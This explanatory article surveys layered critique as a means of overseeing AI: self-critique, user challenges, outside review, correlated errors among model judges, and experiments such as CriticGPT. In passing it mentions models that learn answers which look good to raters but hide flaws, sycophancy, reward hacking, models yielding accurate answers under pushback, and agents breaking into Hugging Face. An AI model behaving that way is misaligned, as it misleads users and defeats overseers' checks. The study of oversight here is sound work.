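# Overseeing AI with layers of critique: model self-critique, user challenge, and public and government review

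## The three layers and what each can change

Overseeing AI with layers of critique means having several parties look for mistakes in an AI system's outputs: the model itself, the people who use it or are affected by it, and bodies outside the developer, such as evaluators, regulators and public panels. A critique here is a statement of what is wrong with an output, specific enough for someone else to check, such as "this man died in April, so he cannot hold the office in May." "This answer is useless" is too vague to count. No known trial has applied all three layers together to the same outputs, and most of the evidence concerns only one or two of them.

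One small mistake shows how the three layers differ. In late May 2025 the Dutch public broadcaster NOS asked Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, who the pope was. Copilot named Francis, although Leo XIV had already succeeded him, and added in the same reply that Francis had died on 21 April 2025. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT also named Francis that week, but didn't give the date of his death. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC, reports all three answers.

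### One answer, three critics

In self-critique, the operator (the company that runs the assistant) has the model, or another copy of it, reread an answer and list the flaws, often before the user receives anything. This might have been enough to catch the error in Copilot's reply, which contradicts itself, but the broadcasters did not try it, so whether it would have worked is unknown. The error in ChatGPT's reply would have been harder to catch because the reply is consistent. A model whose training data ended before April 2025 would have no basis for flagging the error unless the operator also supplied a fresh search.

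Some errors survive a careful reread. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked five AI assistants 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. One question was how many migrants had reached Britain by small boat in the first half of the year. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reported that Gemini took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals and answered 12,210. The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes the arrivals of 1 August, so a critic who only rechecks the arithmetic will miss the error.

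A user challenge is an objection that a user or an affected person raises with the model in conversation, or with its operator through a complaint or appeal. Anyone who had followed the news from Rome could have told Copilot about Leo XIV, and Copilot might have corrected itself, but only in that conversation. The next person to ask would have faced the same risk of a wrong answer unless Microsoft had collected the objection and acted on it.

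People also tend to ask questions because they do not know the answer, which makes it hard for them to object to a wrong one. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini denied that it had happened and suggested a mix-up with a science-fiction film, although two astronauts had spent nine months in orbit on a mission planned for eight days. Sometimes the user makes the mistake. In a test described in *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*, the British consumer group Which? put 40 questions to each of six tools. One question deliberately gave the allowance for tax-free savings as £25,000 instead of £20,000, and ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. An objection can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate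 Claims When Challenged* (2026) describes UNESCO-backed research in which 15 models gave up accurate answers about the climate after users pushed back.

In institutional review, an outside evaluator, regulator, tribunal or public panel examines a model, its outputs or its developer. In one such review, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to four assistants, and their journalists rated 2,709 of the answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of those answers and a significant accuracy problem in 20%, with outdated information among the most common faults. The answer about the pope was one example of a pattern that nobody could have seen from a single chat.

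Some faults are visible only as patterns across many answers. Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority compared four chatbots with two established voting-advice tools. Its report, *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), found that the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in more than 56% of cases, whatever the user had asked. A voter steered to one of those parties had no particular reason to complain.

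The effect of such a finding depends on who makes it. The EBU gathered its answers in May and June, published in October, and could only appeal to developers and regulators. In the BBC's own part of the work, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%, but the rounds used different versions of the products, so ordinary updates may explain the drop. Publication sometimes changes answers more directly. In a separate trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in five months. Some of the assistants gave correct answers days after the charity had published its article, often citing it, while others repeated the error. The fault behind the pope answer has also persisted. In September 2026 the Chinese assistant DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as British prime minister, about two months after Andy Burnham had replaced him.

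A government can restrict access to a model as well as publish reviews of it. In June 2026 the United States required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew both models from all users, as Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* recounts.

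| Layer | Who criticises | What the critic can see | When | What the critic can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-critique | The model, or another copy of it | The question, the answer, and any sources the operator supplies | Within seconds, often before delivery | One answer; later answers too, if the developer trains on the critiques |
| User challenge | A user or an affected person | One conversation or decision, plus what that person happens to know | After the answer or decision | One answer or one decision; training, if the operator collects objections |
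| Institutional review | An evaluator, regulator, tribunal or panel | Many outputs side by side; internal records only where the law or the developer grants access | Before release, or months after it | Nothing directly, if it can only publish; a decision, a release or a withdrawal, if it has legal power |

What a layer can change depends as much on when it acts as on its power. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reserves the word "control" for technical and operational measures that act before or during use, and "oversight" for work that comes afterwards or at the level of policy. Filtering an answer before delivery is therefore control, while appeals, liability for harm and accident reports are oversight, and they repair harm or deter it. Manheim and Homewood also observe that oversight meant to prevent harm depends on control. If an evaluator finds a dangerous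 flaw before release, someone, usually the developer, must still repair the model or hold it back to prevent harm. In the cycle of tests and fixes that NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes, outside evaluators supply findings and the company decides on release.

### Training, ratings and error

A language model is a program that estimates which word or piece of a word comes next in a text. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, then train it further, or fine-tune it, on examples of the behaviour they want. Much of the fine-tuning relies on human ratings. Typically a rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. People cannot rate every answer generated in training, so developers build a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. It gives each answer a score r. In the usual form, the predicted probability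 that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

The language model therefore learns what raters approve of, which matches what is correct only to the extent that raters can tell. Raters can tell whether an answer names the right pope, but checking a long piece of code, or the facts in an essay on an unfamiliar subject, takes far more effort and expertise. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warn in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that if evaluators do not check carefully, a model may learn to give answers that look good to them but contain systematic flaws where human judgement is weak. The problem of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided is called scalable oversight.

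One proposal is to train a model to point out flaws in an answer and let human raters use these critiques in the harder job of judging the answer. This assumes that a critique is easier to judge than the answer. That is plausible for a bug in code, since confirming a bug someone has pointed out takes less work than finding it. It is less obvious when only an expert can assess the critique.

Outside reviewers face the same difficulty. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers who investigated had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as "significantly worse" than human researchers'.

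A critic can miss a real flaw or raise a false alarm by reporting a flaw that isn't real. Recall is the share of real flaws that the critic reports, and precision is the share of reported flaws that are real. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are seriously inaccurate, the proportion in the broadcasters' study, and a critic flags 25 answers, 15 of them correctly. The critic misses five inaccurate answers and wrongly flags ten others, so its recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and its precision is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Flagging all 100 answers would raise recall to 100% but lower precision to 20%.

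Saunders and colleagues had a way to balance false alarms against misses. Their model would critique even a perfect answer when asked, so they also asked it whether the answer contained a flaw and computed a score, Pr[Yes] / (Pr[Yes] + Pr[No]), from the probabilities it gave to the two replies. An operator who requests critiques only when this score is high should get fewer false alarms but more misses. The right balance depends on the use. A false alarm during self-critique can spoil a correct answer, and one from a regulator can keep a sound product off the market, while a flaw missed before release may reach every user.

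### Three uses of critique

People who argue about AI critique often misunderstand each other because they have different uses in mind. The most modest use is to improve a single output, with no benefit beyond it. In one example from Saunders and colleagues, a summary of a story's setting placed it in a medieval kingdom. The critique pointed out that the setting was a video game, and the revised summary named Minecraft.

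Developers can also use critique to train a model. They fine-tune it on the critiques, or on ratings that people gave with the help of critiques, and this changes its later answers. Errors in the critiques or ratings affect those answers too. For instance, if raters favour answers that agree with them, the model may become sycophantic, tending to agree with users even when the evidence is against them.

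Holding a developer to account is different because the company has to answer for what the critic finds. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate, and that AI receives less rigorous outside scrutiny, in several respects, than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Besides being accurate, a critic in this role must be free to publish unwelcome findings, and somebody must be able to demand a response from the company.

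Evidence that a layer of critique works for one purpose is weak evidence that it works for another. Suppose a developer shows that self-critique halves its model's error rate. Users benefit, but a regulator learns little about the developer, because the developer chose the test and reported the result. The broadcasters' study, by contrast, put four companies under public scrutiny without correcting any of the answers its journalists rated.

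### Who proposes layers, and who doubts them

Engineers use defence in depth, which means placing several barriers against a failure because any one of them will sometimes fail. The case for applying it to AI rests on the limits of single barriers. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on what a model is capable of, or reliably forecast what later models will do, and so should not be the main means of ensuring safety. A test can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but it cannot prove that a model lacks one. Further barriers help to the extent that they catch what the others miss.

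Governance writers start from distrust of both companies and governments. In March 2026 Julie Owono proposed "layered accountability" in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. She argues that companies drop their own rules when the rules become inconvenient. Her main example is Anthropic, which in February 2026 removed a pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Governments overreach, as when Gabon suspended Facebook and TikTok, citing false information and cyberbullying among its reasons. Another objection to relying on governments is secrecy. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that the reasoning behind the US government's reviews of AI models stays hidden, so the public has to take the word of officials and companies.

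Owono wants independent oversight boards, civil-society watchdogs, academic laboratories and "user councils" to act together as a counterweight to both. Her model is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on its platforms. She is a founding member. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual cases but not its wider recommendations, though a committee tracks and publishes what Meta does about them. She concedes that Meta chose many of the Board's first members and is still its only funder. She draws seven recommendations from this record. An AI oversight body should have binding powers, choose its own members, act before harm spreads, draw on more professions and on people with direct experience of harm, take money from more than one company, publish whether companies carry out its decisions, and make sure its findings reach investors. Tech Policy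 Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* adds that published decisions create precedents and let outsiders criticise the overseers.

The analogy with posts is imperfect. A platform can carry out a ruling on a post by restoring it or taking it down. An assistant writes a new answer for each user, so a binding ruling on one answer would change very little unless it extended to training or release. Owono's scheme also leaves out self-critique by the model, and its user councils would be standing bodies rather than individual users objecting in a chat.

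Sceptics worry that several weak checks can be mistaken for one strong one. Manheim and Homewood cite earlier critics for whom a human reviewer may provide only a "veneer" of oversight, or an "empty procedural shell" in which the reviewer just ticks a box. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, objects that in public agencies the human reviewer often comes in only after earlier choices of objectives and constraints have shaped what there is to review. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that review without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

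OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 with four outside assessors illustrate this worry. The assessors are respected research groups, and one of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. The terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* allow OpenAI to ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. They also allow Apollo to explain how the redactions limit its conclusions. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak to and may withhold material on grounds of security or intellectual property. Four assessors who depend on one company for what they see could all miss the same thing, and readers could not tell this from the number of assessors.

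## How much protection several layers can add

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests defence in depth for general-purpose AI, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that everyone recommends layers without working out how much protection each one adds. Simple arithmetic gives a first estimate.

### Coverage, detection and correction

A layer of critique removes a share of the flaws that reach it equal to coverage × detection × correction. Coverage is the share of flawed outputs that the critic examines, detection is the share of flaws in those outputs that the critic reports, and correction is the share of reported flaws that someone then repairs. If any of the three is small, the layer removes only a small share of flaws.

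In an invented example, an assistant gives 10,000 answers, 500 of them flawed. The model critiques every answer and finds and repairs 60% of the flawed ones, leaving 200. Users challenge 10% of the remaining flawed answers and win 80% of those challenges, leaving 184. (A later section gives real appeal rates.) An outside reviewer then samples 1% of all the answers and detects 90% of the flaws in the sample, which removes about two more.

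| Layer (invented figures) | Flaws arriving | Coverage | Detection | Correction | Flaws removed | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-critique | 500 | 100% | 60% | 100% | 300 | 200 |
| User challenge | 200 | 100% | 10% | 80% | 16 | 184 |
| Outside review | 184 | 1% | 90% | 100% | about 2 | about 182 |

The reviewer catches the largest share of flaws in the answers reviewed but removes the fewest overall, because the sample contains so few flawed answers. Even perfect detection by the reviewer would barely change the total. If users challenged 20% of the flawed answers they received, they would remove another 16 flaws. Raising the share of flaws caught by self-critique from 60% to 70% would leave 50 fewer for the later layers.

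Late review is worth much more when many flaws have the same cause. Suppose 150 of the 184 flaws remaining after the user challenges come from one outdated source. The reviewer has a 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.9%, chance of both sampling and detecting any particular one of them. The chance of missing all 150 is 0.991^150, or about 26%, so the chance of finding at least one is about 74%. If the developer then traces that flaw to the outdated source and replaces the source, all 150 flaws disappear. On average this removes about 111 flaws, while correcting only the flawed answers the reviewer finds would remove fewer than two.

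Finding the fault mostly helps later users, because those who have already received wrong answers gain nothing unless the operator contacts them. Someone must also recognise that a single wrong answer is a sign of a wider fault. Raising the sample from 1% to 2% would increase the chance of finding the fault to about 93%. Small samples are poor at finding rarer faults, however. At 1%, a fault that caused only ten flawed answers would be found about 9% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the 150 chances of detection are independent, but a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to recognise this kind of flaw will miss all 150, however large the sample.

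### When two layers miss the same flaws

The same problem arises between layers. Let p1 and p2 be the miss rates of two layers, meaning the share of flaws that each one misses in the outputs it examines. The probability that both miss a flaw is

p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Independent layers have a ρ of 0, and two layers with equal miss rates have a ρ of 1 if they miss exactly the same flaws. A negative ρ means that each layer tends to catch what the other misses. With both miss rates at 0.3, independent layers both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9% of flaws. At ρ = 0.5 the second term adds 0.5 × 0.21, and the result is 19.5%.

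Of the flaws that get past the first layer, an independent second layer catches 70%, but at ρ = 0.5 it catches only 35%. An operator who tested each layer alone would measure 70% in either case and would not see the difference. Even at ρ = 0.5, the second layer still cuts the misses from 30% to 19.5%. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about running several AI-written versions of one program, where correlated failures rule out the ideal case without making the extra versions useless.

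The invented example above therefore overstates the protection. In it, the reviewer detects 90% of the flaws that self-critique misses, but self-critique probably removes the easier flaws first. If ρ between self-critique and the reviewer were 0.3, the reviewer would detect about 79% of the remaining flaws.

With three or more layers, the value of ρ for every pair doesn't determine how often all of them miss the same flaw, according to a proof cited in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026). Suppose three layers each miss half of all flaws, and no two are correlated. If the layers were fully independent, all three would miss one flaw in eight. But with the same miss rates and pairwise correlations, the share of flaws that all three miss could be anywhere from zero to one in four.

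### Measured correlations between models

Measuring whether models from different companies could serve as independent layers takes some care, because accurate models often agree simply because both are right. Two models that are each 90% accurate and make independent errors would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, removed this effect with a measure they call CAPA. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by one minus the agreement expected by chance. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives each option. They applied it to the published answers of 130 models on two collections of multiple-choice questions, sorted the models into five groups by accuracy,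 and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

This matters for oversight because models also give higher marks to similar models. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Across all nine judges, higher similarity went with higher marks even after controlling for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

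Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice. Errors were also strongly correlated in a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

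Kim and colleagues then looked for what predicts this agreement. Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often on the Hugging Face data and 2.2 points more often on Helm. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average did so 13.5 points more often than an average pair. Choosing a critic from another company therefore helps somewhat, but choosing two strong models makes shared errors more likely.

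The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both err. It is not a value of ρ, because it doesn't measure how often both err on the same question. It is still directly relevant to judging, because a judge that would have given the same wrong answer will mark that answer as correct. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

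The figure in Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) fits the formula more closely. Nine models from seven families labelled how pairs of sentences relate, and Kohli compared their labels with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Under a standard formula, k judges with average error correlation ρ are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes, which gives about 2.2 for this panel. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such items. The three most strongly correlated pairs were all between models from different companies.

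Those studies compare language models with one another, and a critic built differently might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this in September and October 2026 with two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The study compared them with three recent language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 judgements from seven benchmarks with human ratings, such as marks for learners' essays and chatbot replies.

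They then checked how the language models had answered on the 84 errors about which Jev was most confident. Of 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's mistake, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated a cascade, in which the decision model answers first and passes its uncertain cases to a language model. This often cut costs by more than half. But with the fast, cheaper language models as the second stage, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers chose the uncertainty cut-off with hindsight.

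Some of this agreement may reflect doubtful labels rather than shared mistakes. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items rated by several people, 62 were on items the raters disagreed about. The Decider's training data also includes labels written by an OpenAI model, which could have passed on some of that model's habits. Still, the result suggests that a different design is not enough to make a critic independent.

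### What multiple choice leaves out

A multiple-choice test lists the possible answers, but a critic of an essay or a program must notice that something is wrong and then say what it is. Two critics may reject the same flawed program for different reasons, and only one of the reasons may be right. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's GPT-4o rejected faulty code, its explanation matched the symptom in at least 94.7% of cases on each of three benchmarks, but matched the type of bug in only 58% to 71%. Scoring only whether the critic was right to reject the code misses these mistaken explanations, which can lead a programmer to repair the wrong thing. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not yet extend to free text, so neither their results nor those of Kim and colleagues can be used to estimate ρ for open-ended critique.

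Studies of other open-ended tasks also find shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and found error correlations of 0.91 between two attempts by one model and 0.59 between different models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models correlate at 0.77 on average, against 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These figures describe the size and direction of numerical errors, so they are only indirect evidence of how often two critics would overlook the same flaw. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examines programs that vote on the correct output. Groups of three and five programs achieved about 44% of the reliability gain expected if their failures were independent, and less than 30% when one model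 had written them all.

An experiment on critique itself points to a more moderate correlation. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. A fresh session of Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had produced the texts, found 56 of the errors, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Both models found 35 of the same errors and both missed 65, whereas two independent critics with the same detection rates would both have missed about 54. These counts imply a ρ of about 0.31. Two Claude reviews together found 64 errors, while the mixed pair found 85. The evidence is fragile, however, because Song could not check the Claude reviews against raw output, the program that matched findings to errors was not audited, and the mixed pair was among the better combinations of runs.

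Repeated readings by one model are also far from independent. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had a model look for defects in short programs that had passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones. One reading caught 10.7% of the defective programs, and eight readings together caught 30.0%. Eight independent readings would have caught about 60%.

Critics of very different kinds do better in Dong's data. In one test, an ordinary program checked datasets against their documentation, and a model audited the same datasets. The program flagged 92 of 140 faulty items, the model flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. That implies a ρ of about 0.07, close to independence. In another test, a program that traced each reported number to its source caught all 49 reports with inconsistent numbers but none of the 25 whose numbers were wrong but consistent. The model auditor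 flagged 23 of those 25. Dong created the faults for the tests, so the critics' misses may overlap more on real faults.

People may also complement models, though the evidence is thin. In a case study of one scientific paper, *PRISM* (2026) found almost no overlap between the flaws four human reviewers reported and those an AI reviewer reported. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites earlier work on software tests in which models' errors clustered tightly while human errors were widely spread. None of these studies measures ρ between a model's self-critique and the objections of ordinary users or regulators, the figure needed to estimate how much protection a three-layer system would add.

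### When checking is easier than producing

Hopes for critique rest largely on the assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing it. If this holds, people can oversee a system that outperforms them, and a model can find mistakes in work it could not have done correctly at the first attempt. For example, filling in a Sudoku grid may take an hour, but checking it only requires looking for repeated numbers in each row, column and box.

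Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested how much checking improves accuracy, using 37 models and nine sets of problems. They imagined an operator who keeps requesting new solutions until a checking model accepts one. In the long run, the operator's accuracy equals the share of accepted solutions that are correct. They define verifier gain as this accuracy minus the solver's accuracy without checking.

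If a solver is right 60% of the time and a checker accepts 90% of correct solutions and 50% of wrong ones, then out of 100 solutions the checker accepts 54 correct and 20 wrong. About 73% of the accepted solutions are correct, a gain of 13 points. If the checker also accepts 90% of wrong solutions, the gain is zero even though 58% of its verdicts are right, so a checker's accuracy alone is a poor measure of its usefulness.

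Lu and colleagues found the largest gains when the checker came from a different model family and the smallest when a model checked its own solutions. Mathematical and logical problems benefited most. Models that solved problems better were also more likely to approve their own wrong solutions. One possible reason a second check adds so little is that some recent models already check themselves as they work. The researchers found signs of this in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% of those from DeepSeek's models.

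The assumption fails when checking requires the same knowledge as answering, as with the question about the pope. Omissions are also hard to catch, because the critic must know what should have been there. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 found 58% of the planted factual errors on average but only 21% of the missing functions.

Sometimes nobody has settled what a correct answer would be. Dong examined 57 defective programs that auditors from three model families had all failed to flag. Two models later attributed 44 of them to behaviour that the written instructions had left unspecified. One of these raters was the AI agent that had run the research, so the finding is only suggestive, but it points to a limit that more careful reading cannot remove. Critiques can also be hard to check, so some researchers have models critique the critiques.

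### False alarms when flaws are rare

A critic examines sound outputs as well as flawed ones, so when flaws are rare, most of its reports can be false alarms. In another invented example, a critic detects 90% of flaws and wrongly flags 5% of sound answers. Given 10,000 answers with 500 flaws, it reports 450 real flaws and 475 false alarms, so about half of its reports are right. If earlier layers have already reduced the flaws to 184, the same critic reports about 166 real flaws and 491 false alarms. Only about a quarter of its reports are then right, so people reading them spend more time on false alarms when the early layers work well.

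Measured rates can be much worse. The eight readings that caught 30.0% of the defective programs in Dong's study also flagged 16.0% of the correct ones. At these rates, checking 10,000 programs, 500 of them defective, would find 150 defects and raise 1,520 false alarms. If people spent ten minutes on each report, they would spend nearly two hours for each real defect. Pooling 20 readings from three model families raised the detection rate to 48.2% and the false alarm rate to 36.0%. On the same 10,000 programs, that would find 91 more defects but raise 1,900 more false alarms. The defects in Dong's study had already escaped one set of tests, so a critic might do better on ordinary mistakes.

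*RTLReviewBench* (2026) identifies rejecting correct work as the failure most likely to make an AI reviewer of computer-chip designs unusable. Asking the reviewer for its reasoning before its verdict brought the largest improvement in that study. Instructions also mattered in Dong's work on scientific code. The auditor at first received a whole research problem with code for only one step, and sometimes objected that the code did not solve the whole problem. When Dong named the single step as the task, false alarms on correct code fell from 68.7% to 36.0%, but detection of defective code also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%.

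## Experiments in which model critiques help human evaluators

A critic that raises many false alarms can still be useful if a person reads its reports and discards the bad ones. To test this, researchers ask people to look for flaws in AI outputs, and give only some of them a model's critique. The researchers need to know what is wrong with each output to score the results, so they plant flaws or choose outputs with a known flaw. Otherwise they couldn't distinguish an evaluator who found a real flaw from one who accepted a convincing but false critique, because both report more problems.

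Most of the people in these experiments are paid raters, who are practised readers, so users or regulators might do better or worse with the same help from a model's critique.

### Summaries with planted flaws

The approach goes back to Saunders and colleagues, who built their critic in rounds. Paid labellers wrote questions about more than 2,000 stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages that could be answered by summarising one aspect of the text. The researchers fine-tuned a model on human-written summaries. Labellers then critiqued and improved the model's summaries, and later judged whether the model's own critiques were helpful. After each round, the researchers trained one model on all these tasks so that the critic could use everything the summariser had learned.

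Each question in the experiment had three summaries. The model wrote one, and a person wrote the other two, an honest one and a misleading one with a flaw that was hard to spot. One labeller criticised each summary unaided, while another could see up to eight of the model's critiques and adopt or edit them.

Assisted labellers reported about 50% more flaws than unassisted labellers and took only slightly longer. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without assistance, and their average rating was 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. They found the planted flaw in 45% of the misleading summaries, compared with 27% without assistance, each with a standard error of about five points.

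The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged everyone's critiques. They accepted 71% of the assisted critiques and 73% of the unassisted ones, so assistance barely changed precision. But assisted labellers wrote more critiques, so valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39.

Most of the additional critiques concerned minor flaws, usually omissions from the summary, although labellers also found more serious ones. Labellers edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. The researchers had told them to read no more of the text than they needed, so the model had more to contribute than it would have if they had read carefully.

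### What a model can detect and what it states

If a model can detect that an answer is bad but cannot name the flaw, a human evaluator has nothing to check. Saunders and colleagues measured this gap by having a model write two answers to the same question and choosing between them in three ways. Choosing at random shows how well the model generates answers. Choosing the answer that the model rates as less likely to be flawed shows how well it discriminates. In the third method, which measures critique, the model criticises both answers, a person judges how valid and serious each critique is, and the answer with the less serious critique is chosen.

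The model's own verdicts picked better summaries than its critiques did, by about the same margin for small and large models. Verdicts also did better on a logic puzzle, but critiques did better on six-digit addition and a reading test. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge they do not put into critiques. They also offered a less worrying explanation. A model might recognise a labeller's writing style and have learnt that this labeller's summaries tend to be poor, which would make its verdict useful even if it had detected no particular flaw.

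McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, found failures in the other direction, where critics caught bugs that a classifier missed. They trained classifiers to say whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, their critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. They concluded that such classifiers are a poor way to find out what a model knows, and did not measure the gap between what a model knows and what its critiques report.

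### CriticGPT

The critic in that study, CriticGPT, is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 trained to find faults in code written by ChatGPT. In the first step of training, contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers inserted subtle bugs into its code and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers asked them to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts.

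Each contractor then ranked three model critiques of the sabotaged code together with their own description of the bug. Knowing the bug made it much easier to judge whether a critique had caught it, and contractors agreed with one another more often than they did on ordinary code. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. In automated tests, critics trained without sabotaged code performed far worse.

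Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more invented bugs and more "nitpicks", or trivial complaints. To control this trade-off, the researchers added a search. The critic has to quote a passage of the code and comment on it, several times over, and a program keeps the most promising versions at each stage. From 28 candidates it selects the critique with the highest value of

reward score + λ × number of quoted passages

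where a larger λ favours longer critiques. McAleese and colleagues could not say which λ would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would mean repeating the whole collection of ratings for each value.

One task was to write code that would open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution checked only that the file's path began with those characters, so it would also have allowed files in a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT pointed out this weakness, but it also criticized the code for opening files only for reading, and overstated how much this mattered.

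CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than unassisted contractors did, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors writing shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

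On planted bugs, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The advantage was smaller for natural bugs that a human rater had already caught. For those, a table at the end of the paper shows that contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of cases and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. The paper's abstract reports the comparison with humans, while OpenAI's post about the work, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reports the comparison with ChatGPT, and both round the figure to 63%.

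The researchers also tested teams in which a contractor started from CriticGPT's comments, mostly keeping or deleting them and less often adding new ones. The teams' critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and more thorough than those of people working alone. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's but more than people's. The contractors therefore helped mainly by removing invented bugs, while CriticGPT found most of the real ones.

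Other contractors preferred the teams' critiques to those of unassisted people in 60.4% of cases, no better than CriticGPT's result on its own. OpenAI describes this as people with help outperforming those without it 60% of the time. That overstates the result, because the experiment measured which critiques contractors preferred, not who judged the code more accurately.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that one person had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second person re-rated answers that had been rated flawless, without critiques, the rating was similarly poor in 6% of cases. Some of the difference may come from the critic flagging weaker answers. Because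 nobody had planted the flaws, some may also come from critiques persuading reviewers of problems that weren't real.

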